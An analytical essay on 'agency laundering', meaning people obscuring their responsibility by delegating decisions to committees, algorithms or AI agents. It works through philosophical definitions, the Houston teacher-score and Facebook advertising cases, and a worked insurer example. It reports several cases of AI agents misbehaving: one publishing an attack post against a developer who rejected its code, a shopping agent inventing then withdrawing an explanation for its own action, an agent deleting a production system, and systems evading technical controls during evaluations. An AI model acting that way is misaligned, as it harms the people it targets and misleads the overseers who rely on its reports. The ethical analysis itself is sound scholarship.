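# Agency laundering through delegation to AI systems

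## Responsibility, and how agency laundering evades it

Agency laundering means obscuring one's responsibility for a decision by giving a process, another person or a machine a part in it, and so avoiding having to account for it properly to others. The philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham defined the term in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), with advertising algorithms, ride-hailing apps and court risk scores in mind. People now also hand whole jobs to AI agents, often jobs whose results they cannot check, which raises the question of whether they are laundering their agency.

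In February 2026, for example, a volunteer maintainer named Scott Shambaugh rejected a proposed change to the code of Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) describes the change as a minor speed improvement that was plainly the work of an AI. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh cited a rule that contributions must come from people. The AI agent behind the proposal, named MJ Rathbun, responded with a link to a blog post it had written, about 1,100 words long, that attacked Shambaugh and accused him of prejudice.

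The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh published the operator's statement in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. "I do not know why MJ Rathbun decided" to post the attack, the operator wrote, and said they had neither ordered it nor read it beforehand. They called the project a "social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to look for bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and blog often about the work. When the agent reported that someone had commented, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, the operator told the agent to act more professionally, and kept it running for six days after the post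 went up.

No outsider can confirm this story. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little instruction on method. As Trent (2026) points out in *Don't Blame the Bot*, programmers give ordinary software both the goal and the method, while an agent often receives only the goal. The person or organization that hands over the task is the delegator. A task is uncheckable when the delegator cannot, in practice, confirm that the result is right, as when a shop owner who cannot read code asks an agent for payment software, or a manager asks for a summary of forty thousand contracts. The task given to MJ Rathbun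 was checkable, since anyone can read a blog post in five minutes, but the operator did not check it. A delegator who could have checked and did not has a more obvious failure to answer for than one who could not.

### Role, cause and capacity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility overlaps with accountability, liability, blame and causation, and that philosophers still argue over what sets moral responsibility apart. Rubel and colleagues distinguish the meanings of "responsible" with a story from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). A ship's captain gets drunk and wrecks the ship. A court convicts the captain of criminal negligence, and the captain's employer has to pay for the lost lives and property.

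The captain has **role responsibility** for the ship, meaning the duty to look after it that comes with the post. A captain should foresee bad weather and plot a course around it, much as parents should anticipate what their children will need. Role responsibility also covers duties that people have simply as moral agents, such as handling heavy machinery with care or bargaining in good faith. This breadth matters for AI agents because a hobbyist who runs one at home holds no post but presumably still has a duty not to let it loose on strangers.

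Someone or something is **causally responsible** for an event if an explanation of the event would be inadequate without them. The captain is causally responsible for the wreck because any adequate explanation of it would include the captain and the drinking. Omissions count as well as acts. Several parties can be causally responsible for one event, and they need not all be people. If a faulty autopilot had steered the ship onto the rocks, it would be a key part of the explanation too.

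**Capacity responsibility** is having the abilities and access to information that a person needs before others can hold them responsible. If the captain drank because of extreme clinical anxiety, the captain still caused the wreck but may have lacked the capacity to be responsible for it. The captain may still have had the capacity to be responsible for earlier choices that led there. Ignorance can also remove this capacity, but only if the person could not have found out the relevant facts under reasonable conditions, so it does not excuse someone who chose not to look.

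On this account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if all three are present. An autopilot can cause an outcome but lack the capacity required for responsibility. Legal liability to pay is a separate matter. In Hart's story, the law can make the employer pay for the wreck even if nobody at head office had been drinking.

When a delegator cannot check the result of a task, their capacity for responsibility is harder to establish. They still hold the role and are still part of the causal explanation, but they can claim, sometimes truthfully, that they had no way of knowing the result was wrong. Some philosophers go further and argue that no person is morally responsible for certain harms caused by machines, which they call a responsibility gap.

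### What a responsible person owes

This establishes who is responsible, but not what their responsibility involves. Rubel and colleagues begin with P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), which tied responsibility to the attitudes people take toward one another. We resent a captain who steers drunk onto the rocks and admire one who brings the ship through a storm. If an autopilot brings the ship through, we may be impressed or relieved, but respect for the autopilot would be out of place.

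Marina Oshana pointed out in 1997 that other people's attitudes alone cannot make someone responsible, because an attitude such as resentment is fitting only if the person is responsible already. Oshana proposes that a person is responsible for something when they ought to account for it by stating the beliefs or intentions behind what they did. Angela Smith (2012) similarly holds that to be responsible for something is to be open in principle to demands to justify it, and that blaming someone amounts to making such a demand. Philosophers who take this approach disagree about how being "answerable" relates to being "accountable", but the theory of laundering needs only the claim they share, that a responsible person owes others an explanation of their reasons.

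Giving an account means stating one's *own* reasons and intentions, so describing how the system works is not enough. "The model flagged your file" may be true, and it is a good causal explanation, but it leaves out why somebody let a model flag files.

The AI agent cannot give the account in the delegator's place either. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, describes a technology investor whose shopping agent put four cartons of eggs, 72 in all, into a cart that the investor then checked out. When the investor demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it could find no note on why it had chosen four. It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs on the investor's list, but withdrew that explanation when the investor pointed out that the list had no line for eggs. The case is trivial, and other agents may do better. But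 even an accurate answer would have explained only why the agent added the eggs, not why the investor let an agent fill the cart.

An account also needs someone entitled to hear it. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who holds that accountability exists when an actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify itself to a forum. The forum can ask questions, pass judgment and possibly impose sanctions. Its members may be the people harmed, or others who act for them or exercise oversight, such as lawyers, regulators, journalists and professional societies. Cooper and colleagues argue that this political idea fits with the moral one. Being to blame for a harm is almost always enough to make someone answerable to the forum, and suffering the harm is almost always enough to earn a place in it.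 By that test Shambaugh was entitled to the operator's reasons, but he had no way to enforce the claim because the operator was anonymous.

### The chair and the committee

Agency laundering evades this duty to give an account. The name comes from money laundering, in which a criminal with more illegal cash than they can safely spend mixes it with a legal business's takings to make it all look legal. Rubel and colleagues claim only that people can hide where an action came from by mixing it with other actions that arouse no suspicion. In 2019 they insisted that agency laundering was a concept and a name, "not merely a metaphor". In the 2021 book version of *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, they accept that it is a metaphor and defend it as a help to lay readers. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because a laundered decision may be entirely proper, unlike laundered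 money, which was illegal from the start.

Their main example, Chair, involves no machine. At the fictional Cheese State University, department chairs control the curriculum. One chair wants to get rid of phlogiston studies (phlogiston is the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off). The chair could do it alone by removing courses, reassigning instructors and changing the degree requirements, but would then face the anger of the department's phlogiston scholars. So the chair hands curriculum decisions to a committee and appoints members who the chair knows want the subject gone. The committee abolishes it. When the scholars complain, the chair answers that it was the committee's decision.

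From this example Rubel and colleagues build their definition. A person or organization launders its agency when five things hold together:

1. It is morally responsible for some domain.
2. It sees to it that something else (a process, a person or another body) has some causal responsibility in that domain.
3. It credits that other thing, openly or by implication, with qualities that matter morally, such as neutrality, relevance or reliability.
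4. By these means it obscures how far its own actions explain what happens.
5. As a result, it fails to give an adequate account of events for which it is morally responsible.

The chair meets all of them. The curriculum is part of the chair's job. The committee does help cause the change, which would not have happened as it did without its work, and the manoeuvre is effective because this causal role is real. By appointing a committee, the chair falsely implies that it will weigh the evidence fairly and might reach a conclusion the chair does not expect. The phlogiston scholars believe that the committee deliberated and that the chair only set it up. If they question the chair, they will ask about setting up the committee, and the chair can answer truthfully and at length without explaining why phlogiston studies had to go or how the committee came to have those members.

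Because the definition requires a failed account, it does not cover all delegation. Rubel and colleagues imagine a second chair who also wants the subject gone and knows that any full committee would vote the subject out for having so few friends in the department. This chair delegates anyway, out of a commitment to democratic governance. Most of the definition still fits, and the chair has plausibly even obscured their own part in bringing the subject up for review. But the committee is genuine, the chair has to account only for the choice to form it, and the apparent reason for that choice is the real one. The two cases would look the same to an outsider, since the chairs' wishes, the votes and the results are the same, but the chairs have different reasons for delegating.

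The operator of MJ Rathbun is a less clear example. The 2021 chapter treats merely "blaming the computer" as a straightforward denial of responsibility, which does not by itself meet the definition of agency laundering. The operator's remark about not knowing why the agent "decided" to attack is, on its own, such a denial. But the operator also had a general duty toward the people the agent would deal with, gave the agent its causal role, and presented it as an autonomous scientific coder. It is less clear whether the operator obscured their own part. Their statement, published by The Shamblog, disclosed a good deal, including the curt replies, the lack of review, and the text file that set the agent's personality, which contained the line "Don't stand down". This partial account leaves out why the operator let such an agent publish posts unread, and why it stayed on for six days afterwards.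 If the operator did order or approve the attack, which Shambaugh thought 20% likely, then they, like the first chair, had already made the decision and had something else to attribute it to.

### What is wrong with it

Rubel et al. assume that abolishing phlogiston studies was permissible, to set aside the possibility that the chair's only fault was making a bad decision. Even on that assumption, the chair has deceived colleagues about how the decision was made, in a matter that affects their working lives and that they have a claim to understand.

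They identify a wrong deeper than the deception. The chair has kept colleagues from demanding reasons, and Oshana and Smith hold that responsibility consists in being open to that demand. When someone makes a bad decision openly, the people affected can at least object to that person. Laundering removes that option, whether the decision is good or bad. A chair who fulfills every other duty of the office, and makes the choice a conscientious chair would have made, can still launder agency.

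It is hard to tell from Chair whether agency laundering is more than deception, because the chair does both. The Facebook case in the same article is a better test, since it does not depend on anyone having lied. In 2017 reporters from the news organization ProPublica found that Facebook's automated system would sell them an advertising audience of about 2,200 people whose profiles carried an anti-Semitic phrase. The system flagged the group as too small and suggested further categories, and Facebook approved their advertisement with minor changes. The company explained that algorithms had generated the categories from what users typed into their profiles. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said that Facebook had never intended or anticipated such a use.

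Rubel and colleagues accept that Sandberg's statement was true but still count the case as laundering. Facebook built the system and profited from it. It saved labour costs by running the system with little human oversight, and by selling the categories it implied that they were fit to sell. An explanation focused on the algorithm leads people to scrutinize the algorithm instead of Facebook's reasons for running it with so little oversight. If that is right, a delegator can launder agency without lying, because true statements alone can block the demand for reasons.

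The charge against Facebook is right only if the company owed the public more than it gave, and Rubel and colleagues concede that their view of its duties will be controversial. One could instead blame the users who typed the phrases, or the advertisers who would buy such an audience. Rubel and colleagues reply that other people's wrongdoing does not reduce Facebook's own responsibility, and that its promise to fix the problem shows that the problem was within its control. If Facebook had been merely negligent, they add, it would still have laundered "whatever degree of agency it had". These replies are fair, but they expose a weakness in the definition, which depends on the word "adequate" but gives no measure of it. A severe reader could therefore find laundering in almost any terse company statement about a software fault. The charge is strongest when, as with the chair, one can name the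 specific reason the delegator withheld.

### Scapegoats, bias and masks

People were criticized for blaming machines long before the term "agency laundering" existed. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability that computers create. So many people work on a system that no one can find the culprit, developers treat bugs as if they were natural hazards, software companies claim ownership of their products but disclaim liability for them, and people blame the computer.

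Nissenbaum's point about the computer as scapegoat was as much psychological as moral. Once people have one explanation for an error, they tend to underestimate "the further role and responsibility of human agents". The computer is a believable culprit because it does work that people in positions of responsibility used to do. But the computer is no more to blame than the bullet in a shooting, which helps cause the harm without intending it.

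Nissenbaum returned to the argument a quarter of a century later in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, written with Cooper and other colleagues. They argue that with machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data, a statistic can be the scapegoat. They imagine a model that detects tumours with 94% accuracy, both in testing and in use. Its engineers can attribute every missed tumour to the expected error and say that the model performs as promised, as though no human decision lay behind the error rate. If that excuse fails for a particular patient, they can call the case a bug, and if nobody accepts that, they can go back to the error rate. The scapegoat can also be a person. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control.

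Scapegoating and laundering overlap but are not the same. Cooper and colleagues allow that people may blame a system inadvertently, as when victims cannot work out who did what and settle for blaming the software. Those victims are scapegoating a computer, but they have no agency of their own to launder. Scapegoating also needs no preparation, since anyone can blame the machine after something goes wrong, and the audience can recognize this as a denial and keep asking who is responsible. The 2021 chapter calls laundering "more insidious". The launderer has given the machine a real role and vouched for it beforehand, so the audience may not realize that there is anything left to ask.

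Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, used the image of laundering in a 2016 conference talk, published on his site Idle Words as *The Moral Economy of Tech*. Speaking with heavy irony as one of the programmers, he said that people could accuse them of manipulating algorithms for their own benefit, so they had turned to machine learning, "an ingenious way of disclaiming responsibility for anything". He called it "like money laundering for bias". Rubel and colleagues give the example of predictive policing. If police have watched Black communities more closely than others, their records will reflect it, and a model built on those records will reproduce the bias while appearing mathematically neutral.

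Cegłowski's remark is narrower than the definition of agency laundering. It concerns only bias in machine learning, but agency can also be laundered through a committee, and the laundering can hide any kind of wrong or none. His remark is also about laundering the prejudice in the data, whereas the definition is about laundering the delegator's own agency, which stays hidden even if the data are unbiased. Because he was giving a talk and not building a theory, he did not explain what laundering consists of or why it is wrong.

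Also in 2016, Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst described masking in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. In masking, someone uses data mining to discriminate on purpose and hides that intent behind the system. A lender who wanted to turn away some group, for instance, might choose inputs that track membership in it and then cite the score. This is close to Chair, because the outcome is fixed first and the procedure exists to deliver it. But a person can mask without holding any particular role or vouching for the system's neutrality, and what they hide is always an intent to discriminate. The chair who drops phlogiston studies for sound academic reasons launders agency without any such intent. Masking is also deliberate by definition, whereas Rubel and colleagues think that a person might launder their agency inadvertently under their definition. They leave open how much that would matter morally.

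## The case that delegating uncheckable work to an AI agent is laundering

Rubel, Castro and Pham were not writing about AI agents, so anyone who accuses people of using such agents to launder agency has to argue from older cases. In the closest one, the Houston school district dismissed teachers based on scores that nobody could audit in practice.

### Houston's teacher scores

The scores came from EVAAS, a value-added model, which is a statistical method that uses pupils' test results to estimate how much each teacher contributed to them. According to *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, nobody could audit the system because the scores depended on one another so heavily that recalculating one meant recalculating them all, which was complex and very expensive. If a teacher suspected a mistake, neither the teacher nor the district could prove whether there was one.

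The district still said, in its answer to a lawsuit by the teachers' union, that EVAAS reliably measured student progress. Rubel and colleagues reply that this is largely irrelevant even if true, because measuring students' progress doesn't show how much their teacher contributed to it. Even a perfect measure of progress could therefore be a poor guide to which teachers to dismiss. In 2014 the American Statistical Association pointed out that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on the test scores that such models use.

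The case fits all five conditions in the definition of laundering. As the employer, the district was responsible for hiring, firing and promoting teachers. By using EVAAS in those decisions, it made the scores part of the explanation for who lost their job. It called the scores reliable and treated them as reliable by using them in such serious decisions. It obscured its own role by repeatedly pointing to the one thing EVAAS may have done well, which drew attention away from its choice to dismiss people based on a measure of something they mostly did not control. It gave the dismissed teachers a faulty account by telling them they were ineffective.

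Rubel and colleagues add that the district's claim was likely untrue. Their evidence does not show this, because a poor measure leaves open whether any particular teacher was good or bad. But for the charge of laundering, it is enough that the district stated as a finding something its scores could not establish.

Houston is a weaker precedent for uncheckable work than it looks, because most of the charge rests on what the scores measured, not on the fact that nobody could audit them. If the district had dismissed teachers using a simple measure of pupils' progress that any teacher could recalculate on paper, its account would have been just as faulty. The lack of an audit also left teachers without an answer if they accepted the measure but thought the district had their own score wrong.

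### Facebook's advertising categories

Facebook's automated advertising system, which sold ProPublica's reporters advertising aimed at an anti-Semitic audience in 2017, meets the same conditions. Facebook had authority over its own platform. Rubel and colleagues point out that it already removed some content and restricted some advertisements, in reply to the objection that it was only a conduit for what its members wrote. They add that a view about how members communicate doesn't settle what a company owes when it sells advertising. Facebook's algorithms also played a key part in determining who saw which advertisement. Among other categories, they suggested "Second Amendment", the part of the US constitution on the right to bear arms, to the reporters, presumably because some users had listed it alongside the anti-Semitic phrase.

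Unlike Houston, Facebook vouched for its system only implicitly, by selling the categories with so little oversight. It said it had never intended them to be used that way, but that did not explain the company's own choices.

Facebook could have checked the categories. Anybody there who had read the name of the offending category would have seen what was wrong with it, but Facebook had saved on staff to read it. In Houston, by contrast, officials could not have worked out whether a score was right, however much they read. People who delegate to AI agents are often in both positions, because they save the labour of checking and might not recognize an error if they checked.

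One could defend Facebook by saying that no developer there meant to help anti-Semites, and that nobody can predict everything such a complex system will do. Rubel and colleagues answer that the company's responsibility does not reduce to any one developer's. They also cite Coeckelbergh and Wackers, who hold that organizations running complex and vulnerable systems must not only obey the law but also use some imagination about what could go wrong. If that is right, a delegator who says "we could not have predicted it" is giving a reason why they should have taken more care.

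### From scores to agents

Rubel and colleagues' closest example to an AI agent comes from Andreas Matthias, who wrote about the responsibility gap in 2004 and imagined an AI toy that injures a child while learning its way around a new home. Rubel and colleagues add a manufacturer that sold the toy without fully testing whether it could knock a toddler over, even though selling it implied that it was safe for toddlers. The manufacturer may have been careless, but it has not yet hidden anything. It launders its agency if it then says that it could not have anticipated the injury because the machine's learning process was opaque. Appealing to the responsibility gap can therefore be a way to launder agency, whether or not such gaps exist, which Rubel and colleagues leave open. They also describe "preemptive laundering", in which someone sets up a system in order to avoid having to account for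 what it does.

Most people who give an AI agent work they cannot check have no such plan. The argument that they still launder their agency has four steps, only some of which come from Rubel and colleagues.

The argument starts from the claim that delegating a task implies that the agent can do it. It applies the reasoning from the Houston, Facebook and toy cases to a new kind of system. It is convincing when other people will rely on the result, but less so when the delegator has said that the whole thing is a trial. The operator of MJ Rathbun later called that project a social experiment, although Shambaugh could not have known this when he rejected the agent's code.

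The next claim is that a delegator who cannot check the work has no evidence of their own that the agent can do it. This claim goes beyond Rubel and colleagues, whose definition does not include the inability to check. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, calls the distance between what a user asks for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". It examines three ways of overseeing that gap: auditing the agent's work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens, and steering it along the way. All three require someone who can recognize a bad result. A shop owner who cannot read code could go through a complete log of what the agent did to the payment software and still not know whether it had done the work correctly.

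But the shop owner may have other people's evidence, such as published test results, a supplier's guarantee or the experience of the shop next door, and this can be better than anything the owner could gather alone. So the claim supports only a narrower accusation, that the delegator passes on somebody else's assurance as if it were their own. This matters most when the person relying on the assurance would have wanted to know its source.

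The next step in the argument is that when the result is bad, the delegator can only point to the agent. This comes partly from the toy example, where the manufacturer points to an opaque machine. Medsker and Virmani (2026) make the same complaint about AI agents in *The accountability vacuum*, an article on the site AIhub. They call an appeal to an agent's "autonomous behavior" a "terminal explanation" because it seems to account for a failure and so ends the inquiry before anyone has found who is responsible. Their example is an agent that deletes a production environment, the live system on which a business runs. They argue that the deletion traces back to the people who defined the agent's permissions, designed its training and authorized its use.

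They say that human choices like these are always behind what looks like a machine's decision. Those choices explain why the deletion was possible, but they are less helpful in explaining why the agent deleted those files that afternoon. A delegator who says they cannot explain that may be telling the truth. The delegator can still explain why they gave the agent permission to delete files and why they let it work on the live system, so "can only point to the agent" is too strong. They also have to account for the decision to delegate, and pointing to the agent is a way of avoiding that.

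The last claim is that the people affected get no reasons, which is the deeper wrong that Rubel and colleagues found in the case of the chair who hid behind a committee. Chirag Shah (2026), whose book *Agent Nation* is about autonomous AI, writes that when several organizations are involved, "everyone in the chain has a defensible answer and the harmed person has none." The vendor says it only built the software, the employer says it only bought it, and the model cannot answer at all.

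AI agents complicate this claim in a way that EVAAS did not, because they will write well-worded reasons of any length on request. But a delegator who cannot check a decision usually cannot check the reasons for it either. The investor had this problem when the shopping agent blamed a line that was not on the list. If the delegator forwards those reasons, the person affected receives one more piece of unchecked work. This is arguably worse than receiving only a score, which at least looks as though it needs explaining.

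### An insurer with 4,000 claims

Suppose a home insurer lets an AI agent decide 4,000 claims a month, and its staff have time to review only 40 of them, picked at random. Suppose also that the agent gets 3% of its decisions wrong, or 120 a month, and the insurer does not know this. On average, the reviewers will find about one of these mistakes a month, and the other 119 or so will go out. In about three months out of ten they will find none, since the chance that all 40 decisions are correct is 0.97 to the power of 40, or about 0.30.

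The insurer therefore learns very little from one clean month. An agent that was wrong 7.2% of the time, or nearly 290 times a month, would still have a 5% chance of getting all 40 sampled files right. The insurer would learn much more from twelve clean months in a row. An agent would need an error rate as low as 0.6%, or about 25 bad decisions a month, to have a 5% chance of getting all 480 sampled files right.

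An insurer that reviews only 1% of decisions can still learn a good deal about its agent's reliability, provided that it picks the files at random, the agent stays the same, and the reviewers can tell a right decision from a wrong one. After a year of clean samples, it can honestly vouch for the agent based on its own evidence, even though it cannot confirm each claim. An insurer that uses its 40 reviews on the customers who complain the loudest has no such evidence, because it learns nothing about the people who accepted a wrong refusal and went away. The shop owner with the payment software is worse off than either insurer, because sampling doesn't help someone who cannot judge any of the items.

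Suppose one of the 3,960 claims comes from a policyholder with a flooded kitchen. The insurer sends a letter saying that it has refused to pay "after a full assessment". When the policyholder calls to ask why, an employee opens the file and reads out the AI agent's note that the damage looked gradual, but nobody at the company has looked at the photographs.

The conditions for laundering all seem to hold. The insurer owes its customers a decision under their contracts, and it gave the agent a real part in making that decision. By using the words "full assessment" and letting the agent decide, the insurer implies that the agent is reliable. The policyholder naturally assumes that the insurer has considered the claim, and does not learn that it chose to have so few staff that almost certainly none of them would. On the phone call, the policyholder hears the agent's reasons for the refusal but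 none of the insurer's reasons for leaving the decision to an agent.

The insurer could say that its staff review the agent's decisions, but this would be true of only 40 of them. The claim would make things worse, because the 3,960 decisions that nobody reviewed would seem as credible as those 40. Rubel and colleagues note that placing a human in an automated process can obscure responsibility just as well as automation can.

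Work that nobody can check in practice could often be checked if the delegator were willing to pay more. If a review takes an hour and a full-time employee has 150 hours a month for the job, the insurer could read every claim with 27 reviewers. It has decided that this costs too much, which may be sensible, but a policyholder might fairly ask to hear that cost was one of the reasons. Similarly, the shop owner could hire a programmer.

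Suppose the letter had instead said that an AI agent decided the claim, that staff read one decision in a hundred and did not read this one, and that the insurer works this way because it is quicker and cheaper. The agent would still make 120 mistakes a month, and the policyholder's kitchen would still be wet. The insurer would still be responsible for claims, and the agent would play the same part in deciding them. But the insurer would no longer vouch for more than it knows, and the policyholder could see the insurer's choice and object to it.

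Under the definition, this second insurer probably does not launder its agency, even if it has no idea why the agent refused the claim. The definition covers a failure to give an account only when it results from obscuring one's own part. Rubel and colleagues call the failed account the crux of laundering, and in their cases it is. But when the work is uncheckable, neither insurer can give its own reasons for the individual refusal. The two insurers differ because the first hid its part behind an assurance it could not back. The argument against uncheckable delegation is therefore strong against delegators who give such an assurance, openly or by keeping quiet, and much weaker against those who say plainly that they cannot check. The policyholder may well think the second insurer unfair or careless, but those are separate complaints, and the honest letter makes them easier to bring.

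### The charge today

People who work on AI governance now make the accusation in public, usually in broader terms. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether they agreed that "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), 21 of the 29 experts who answered agreed (55%) or strongly agreed (17%), while 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed and 10% were neutral.

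Two members of the majority spoke of laundering. Amit Shah, chief executive of Instalily.ai, called the phrase "autonomous decision maker" a "governance fiction" that allows "blame laundering with better vocabulary". Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore distinguished an engineer's sense of autonomy from the moral or legal one, and warned that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for firms and governments to launder responsibility. He described the result this way: "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, made the related point that people build agents, companies deploy them and somebody profits from what they decide.

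Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University strongly disagreed, arguing that governance does not necessarily fail when it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. The statement predicted failure without qualification, so one working arrangement of this kind would prove Marwala right. Katia Walsh of the investment firm Apollo Global Management would not treat agents as autonomous decision makers when the stakes are high, but thought that in other contexts "it may be just fine". Walsh's view fits the theory of laundering quite well, since few people demand an account of low-stakes decisions such as how an agent booked a restaurant.

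The 72% vote is weaker support for the charge than it appears. The panel voted on whether a style of governance will fail, and someone could agree for reasons unrelated to blame, such as agents making too many mistakes. The statement also did not mention whether anyone can check an agent's work. And the panel was objecting to a way of talking about agents. Houston laundered its agency through a system presented as a measuring instrument, not a decision maker, so even a company that scrupulously calls its agent a tool could do the same.

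Chesterman's *They can book trips and manage work projects* (2026), which appeared in Singapore's Straits Times the following month, is more cautious. It holds that the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, and that harder questions arise when delegation turns into loss of control. One of its examples is OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that highly capable systems had evaded technical controls during cybersecurity evaluations. When an agent evades the limits its delegator set, "the agent did it" is closer to a fair description. A critic then has to ask about the earlier decision to run the agent behind those limits, which may have been reasonable.

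In March 2026 Adam Schiavi, a critical care doctor and part-time bioethicist at Johns Hopkins Hospital, used the term "responsibility laundering" in *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, an opinion essay in Undark. The essay starts from the attack on Shambaugh but argues against giving AI systems legal personhood. Schiavi thinks that even limited personhood would make official an excuse people already use, that the agent did it, not them. He thinks a legal person that can act in public but cannot answer for what it does would cause harms that are "everyone's problem but nobody's fault".

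Schiavi's reason comes from medicine. Clinicians sometimes make a justified decision but still feel they have failed someone, because no option met every obligation. Medical ethicists call what is left over "moral residue", and someone has to carry it. An agent can produce reasons and imitate regret, but it cannot bear a penalty, repair the damage or ask forgiveness. This explains why pointing to an agent is so unsatisfying, even when the agent's explanation is accurate. The argument shows less about delegators, because few of them claim that their agent is a person. The first insurer left its policyholder without an answer while making no claims about the agent's status.

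Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, come closest to the question of checking. They use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost when a public body brings in AI systems whose moral status is disputed. Officials in a bureaucracy already pass much of their responsibility upward, following rules they may not like and carrying little blame for decisions that comply with them. Schmitz and Bryson regard this as legitimate in a democracy because the chain of responsibility ends with elected representatives. The arrangement also depends on the threat of penalties, which has some effect on officials because they value their rank, pay and freedom. An AI system has nothing comparable to lose, so if the chain ends in one, there is nobody to hold to account.

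Schmitz and Bryson nevertheless conclude that ethics sinks are avoidable. They attribute them to bad design of the technology or the institution, and want people to see such design as plainly negligent. They warn that believing AI is inevitably unaccountable can make it so, because an agency that expects no records will buy a system that keeps none. One of their three requirements is that staff who work with AI can verify that the system functions correctly. Neither Houston's officials nor the shop owner could have met it, though Schmitz and Bryson write only about public bodies. They also derive the requirement from the theory of bureaucracy, not from cases. The insurer could meet it with a proper random sample, since the requirement is to verify the system, not every decision.

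### Whether laundering is only a metaphor

The accusation of agency laundering does not depend on the metaphor. People use the word "laundering" so freely that a sceptic may wonder whether it is just a colourful way of saying that someone avoids blame. Rubel and colleagues reply that money laundering is a metaphor too. The law defines that crime without relying on the metaphor, and the five conditions are meant to do the same for agency laundering. Without using the word, one can still say that the first insurer concealed its own part in a refusal by vouching for an agent it had not tested, and so left the policyholder without the reasons for the refusal.

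They also argue that the concept identifies a wrong that other descriptions miss. It is not obvious that Facebook did anything wrong simply by building an automated advertising system that bad people could exploit. They think Facebook still wronged people by mixing up its own actions with the system's, so that nobody could get an account of what Facebook itself had done. Without a name for this wrong, critics would have to prove that the system itself was wrongful or drop the complaint.

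This defence works better for the definition than for every use of the word "laundering". Schiavi calls the excuse "It wasn't me" responsibility laundering, but by Rubel and colleagues' standard it is a plain denial, and becomes laundering only if the speaker also vouched for the agent and hid behind it. Amit Shah states no conditions for "blame laundering". The word also suggests a crime. American law treats someone as a money launderer only if they knew that the money came from unlawful activity, whereas an insurer can meet all five conditions while sincerely believing that its agent is excellent. Calling that insurer a launderer suggests bad faith, which the definition does not require anyone to prove.

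## The case that such delegation need not launder anything

An insurer probably does not launder its agency if it tells a customer that an AI agent refused the claim and that no employee looked at it. Defenders of AI agents can generalize from this case to argue that delegators hide nothing if they openly accept responsibility for their decision to delegate, even if they cannot check the agent's work. They can also argue, separately, that nobody is responsible for some of the things machines do, so in those cases there is no responsibility to hide. A delegator cannot use both arguments about the same decision, since the first requires accepting responsibility for it.

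### Owning the decision to delegate

In the case Rubel and colleagues call Democratic Chair, the second chair sets up a genuine committee for democratic reasons, knowing that it will abolish phlogiston studies. This chair did not pick the members to get that result, so foreseeing an outcome is not enough for laundering, even though one might object that someone who knows what a procedure will produce has in effect already made the decision.

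Suppose a bank's staff used to refuse one loan application in five, and trials show that an AI agent will refuse about the same share. If the bank switches to the agent to give applicants faster answers, and says so, it foresees many refusals but doesn't hide why it switched. If it instead chose an agent that refuses one in three because it wanted fewer risky borrowers, and told applicants the change was about speed, it would be doing what the original chair did by packing the committee.

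Rubel and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a machine. They imagine a public agency that has to estimate how likely people accused of a crime are to reoffend. Its staff make arbitrary assessments, so it adopts scoring software and acknowledges that the software is also biased. Perhaps nobody is responsible for a particular wrong score. But the agency is open about its decision to use the software, and it isn't using it to avoid accounting for something else it did.

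This example offers better support than Democratic Chair to someone who openly gives an AI agent work they cannot check, because the agency does not have to explain each score. The agency does need a good reason for delegating, and the reason it gives in public must be the real one.

A company can be open about using software to steer people. Uber's app tells drivers when they are close to an earnings goal, and sends them their next ride request before they have dropped off the current passenger. Critics, including some drivers, call this manipulative. Rubel and colleagues do not count it as laundering, because Uber is plainly trying to keep drivers on the road and a spokesperson said so to the New York Times.

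They do count Uber's use of surge pricing, the higher fares it charges when passengers outnumber drivers, as laundering. The app predicts a surge and prompts drivers to work, and if enough of them turn up, the fare returns to normal. Travis Kalanick, Uber's cofounder and former chief executive, said of surge pricing, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." But Uber designed the pricing and sent the message that brought a driver to Times Square on New Year's Eve for a surge that had ended by the time they arrived.

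The drivers who dislike the reminders may be right to call them unfair, and they know to complain to Uber. Still, a remark to a newspaper provides little openness, since many drivers will never have read it. A delegator who wants credit for taking responsibility for a decision should tell the people it affects.

### A judge and a risk score

*State v. Loomis* (2016) shows what taking responsibility for a decision can involve. A Wisconsin trial judge gave Loomis a sentence in the maximum range and referred to his scores from COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The judge also gave other reasons, including Loomis's behavior under earlier supervision. The state's supreme court found no error, because those independent factors supported the judge's view and the scores had not determined it.

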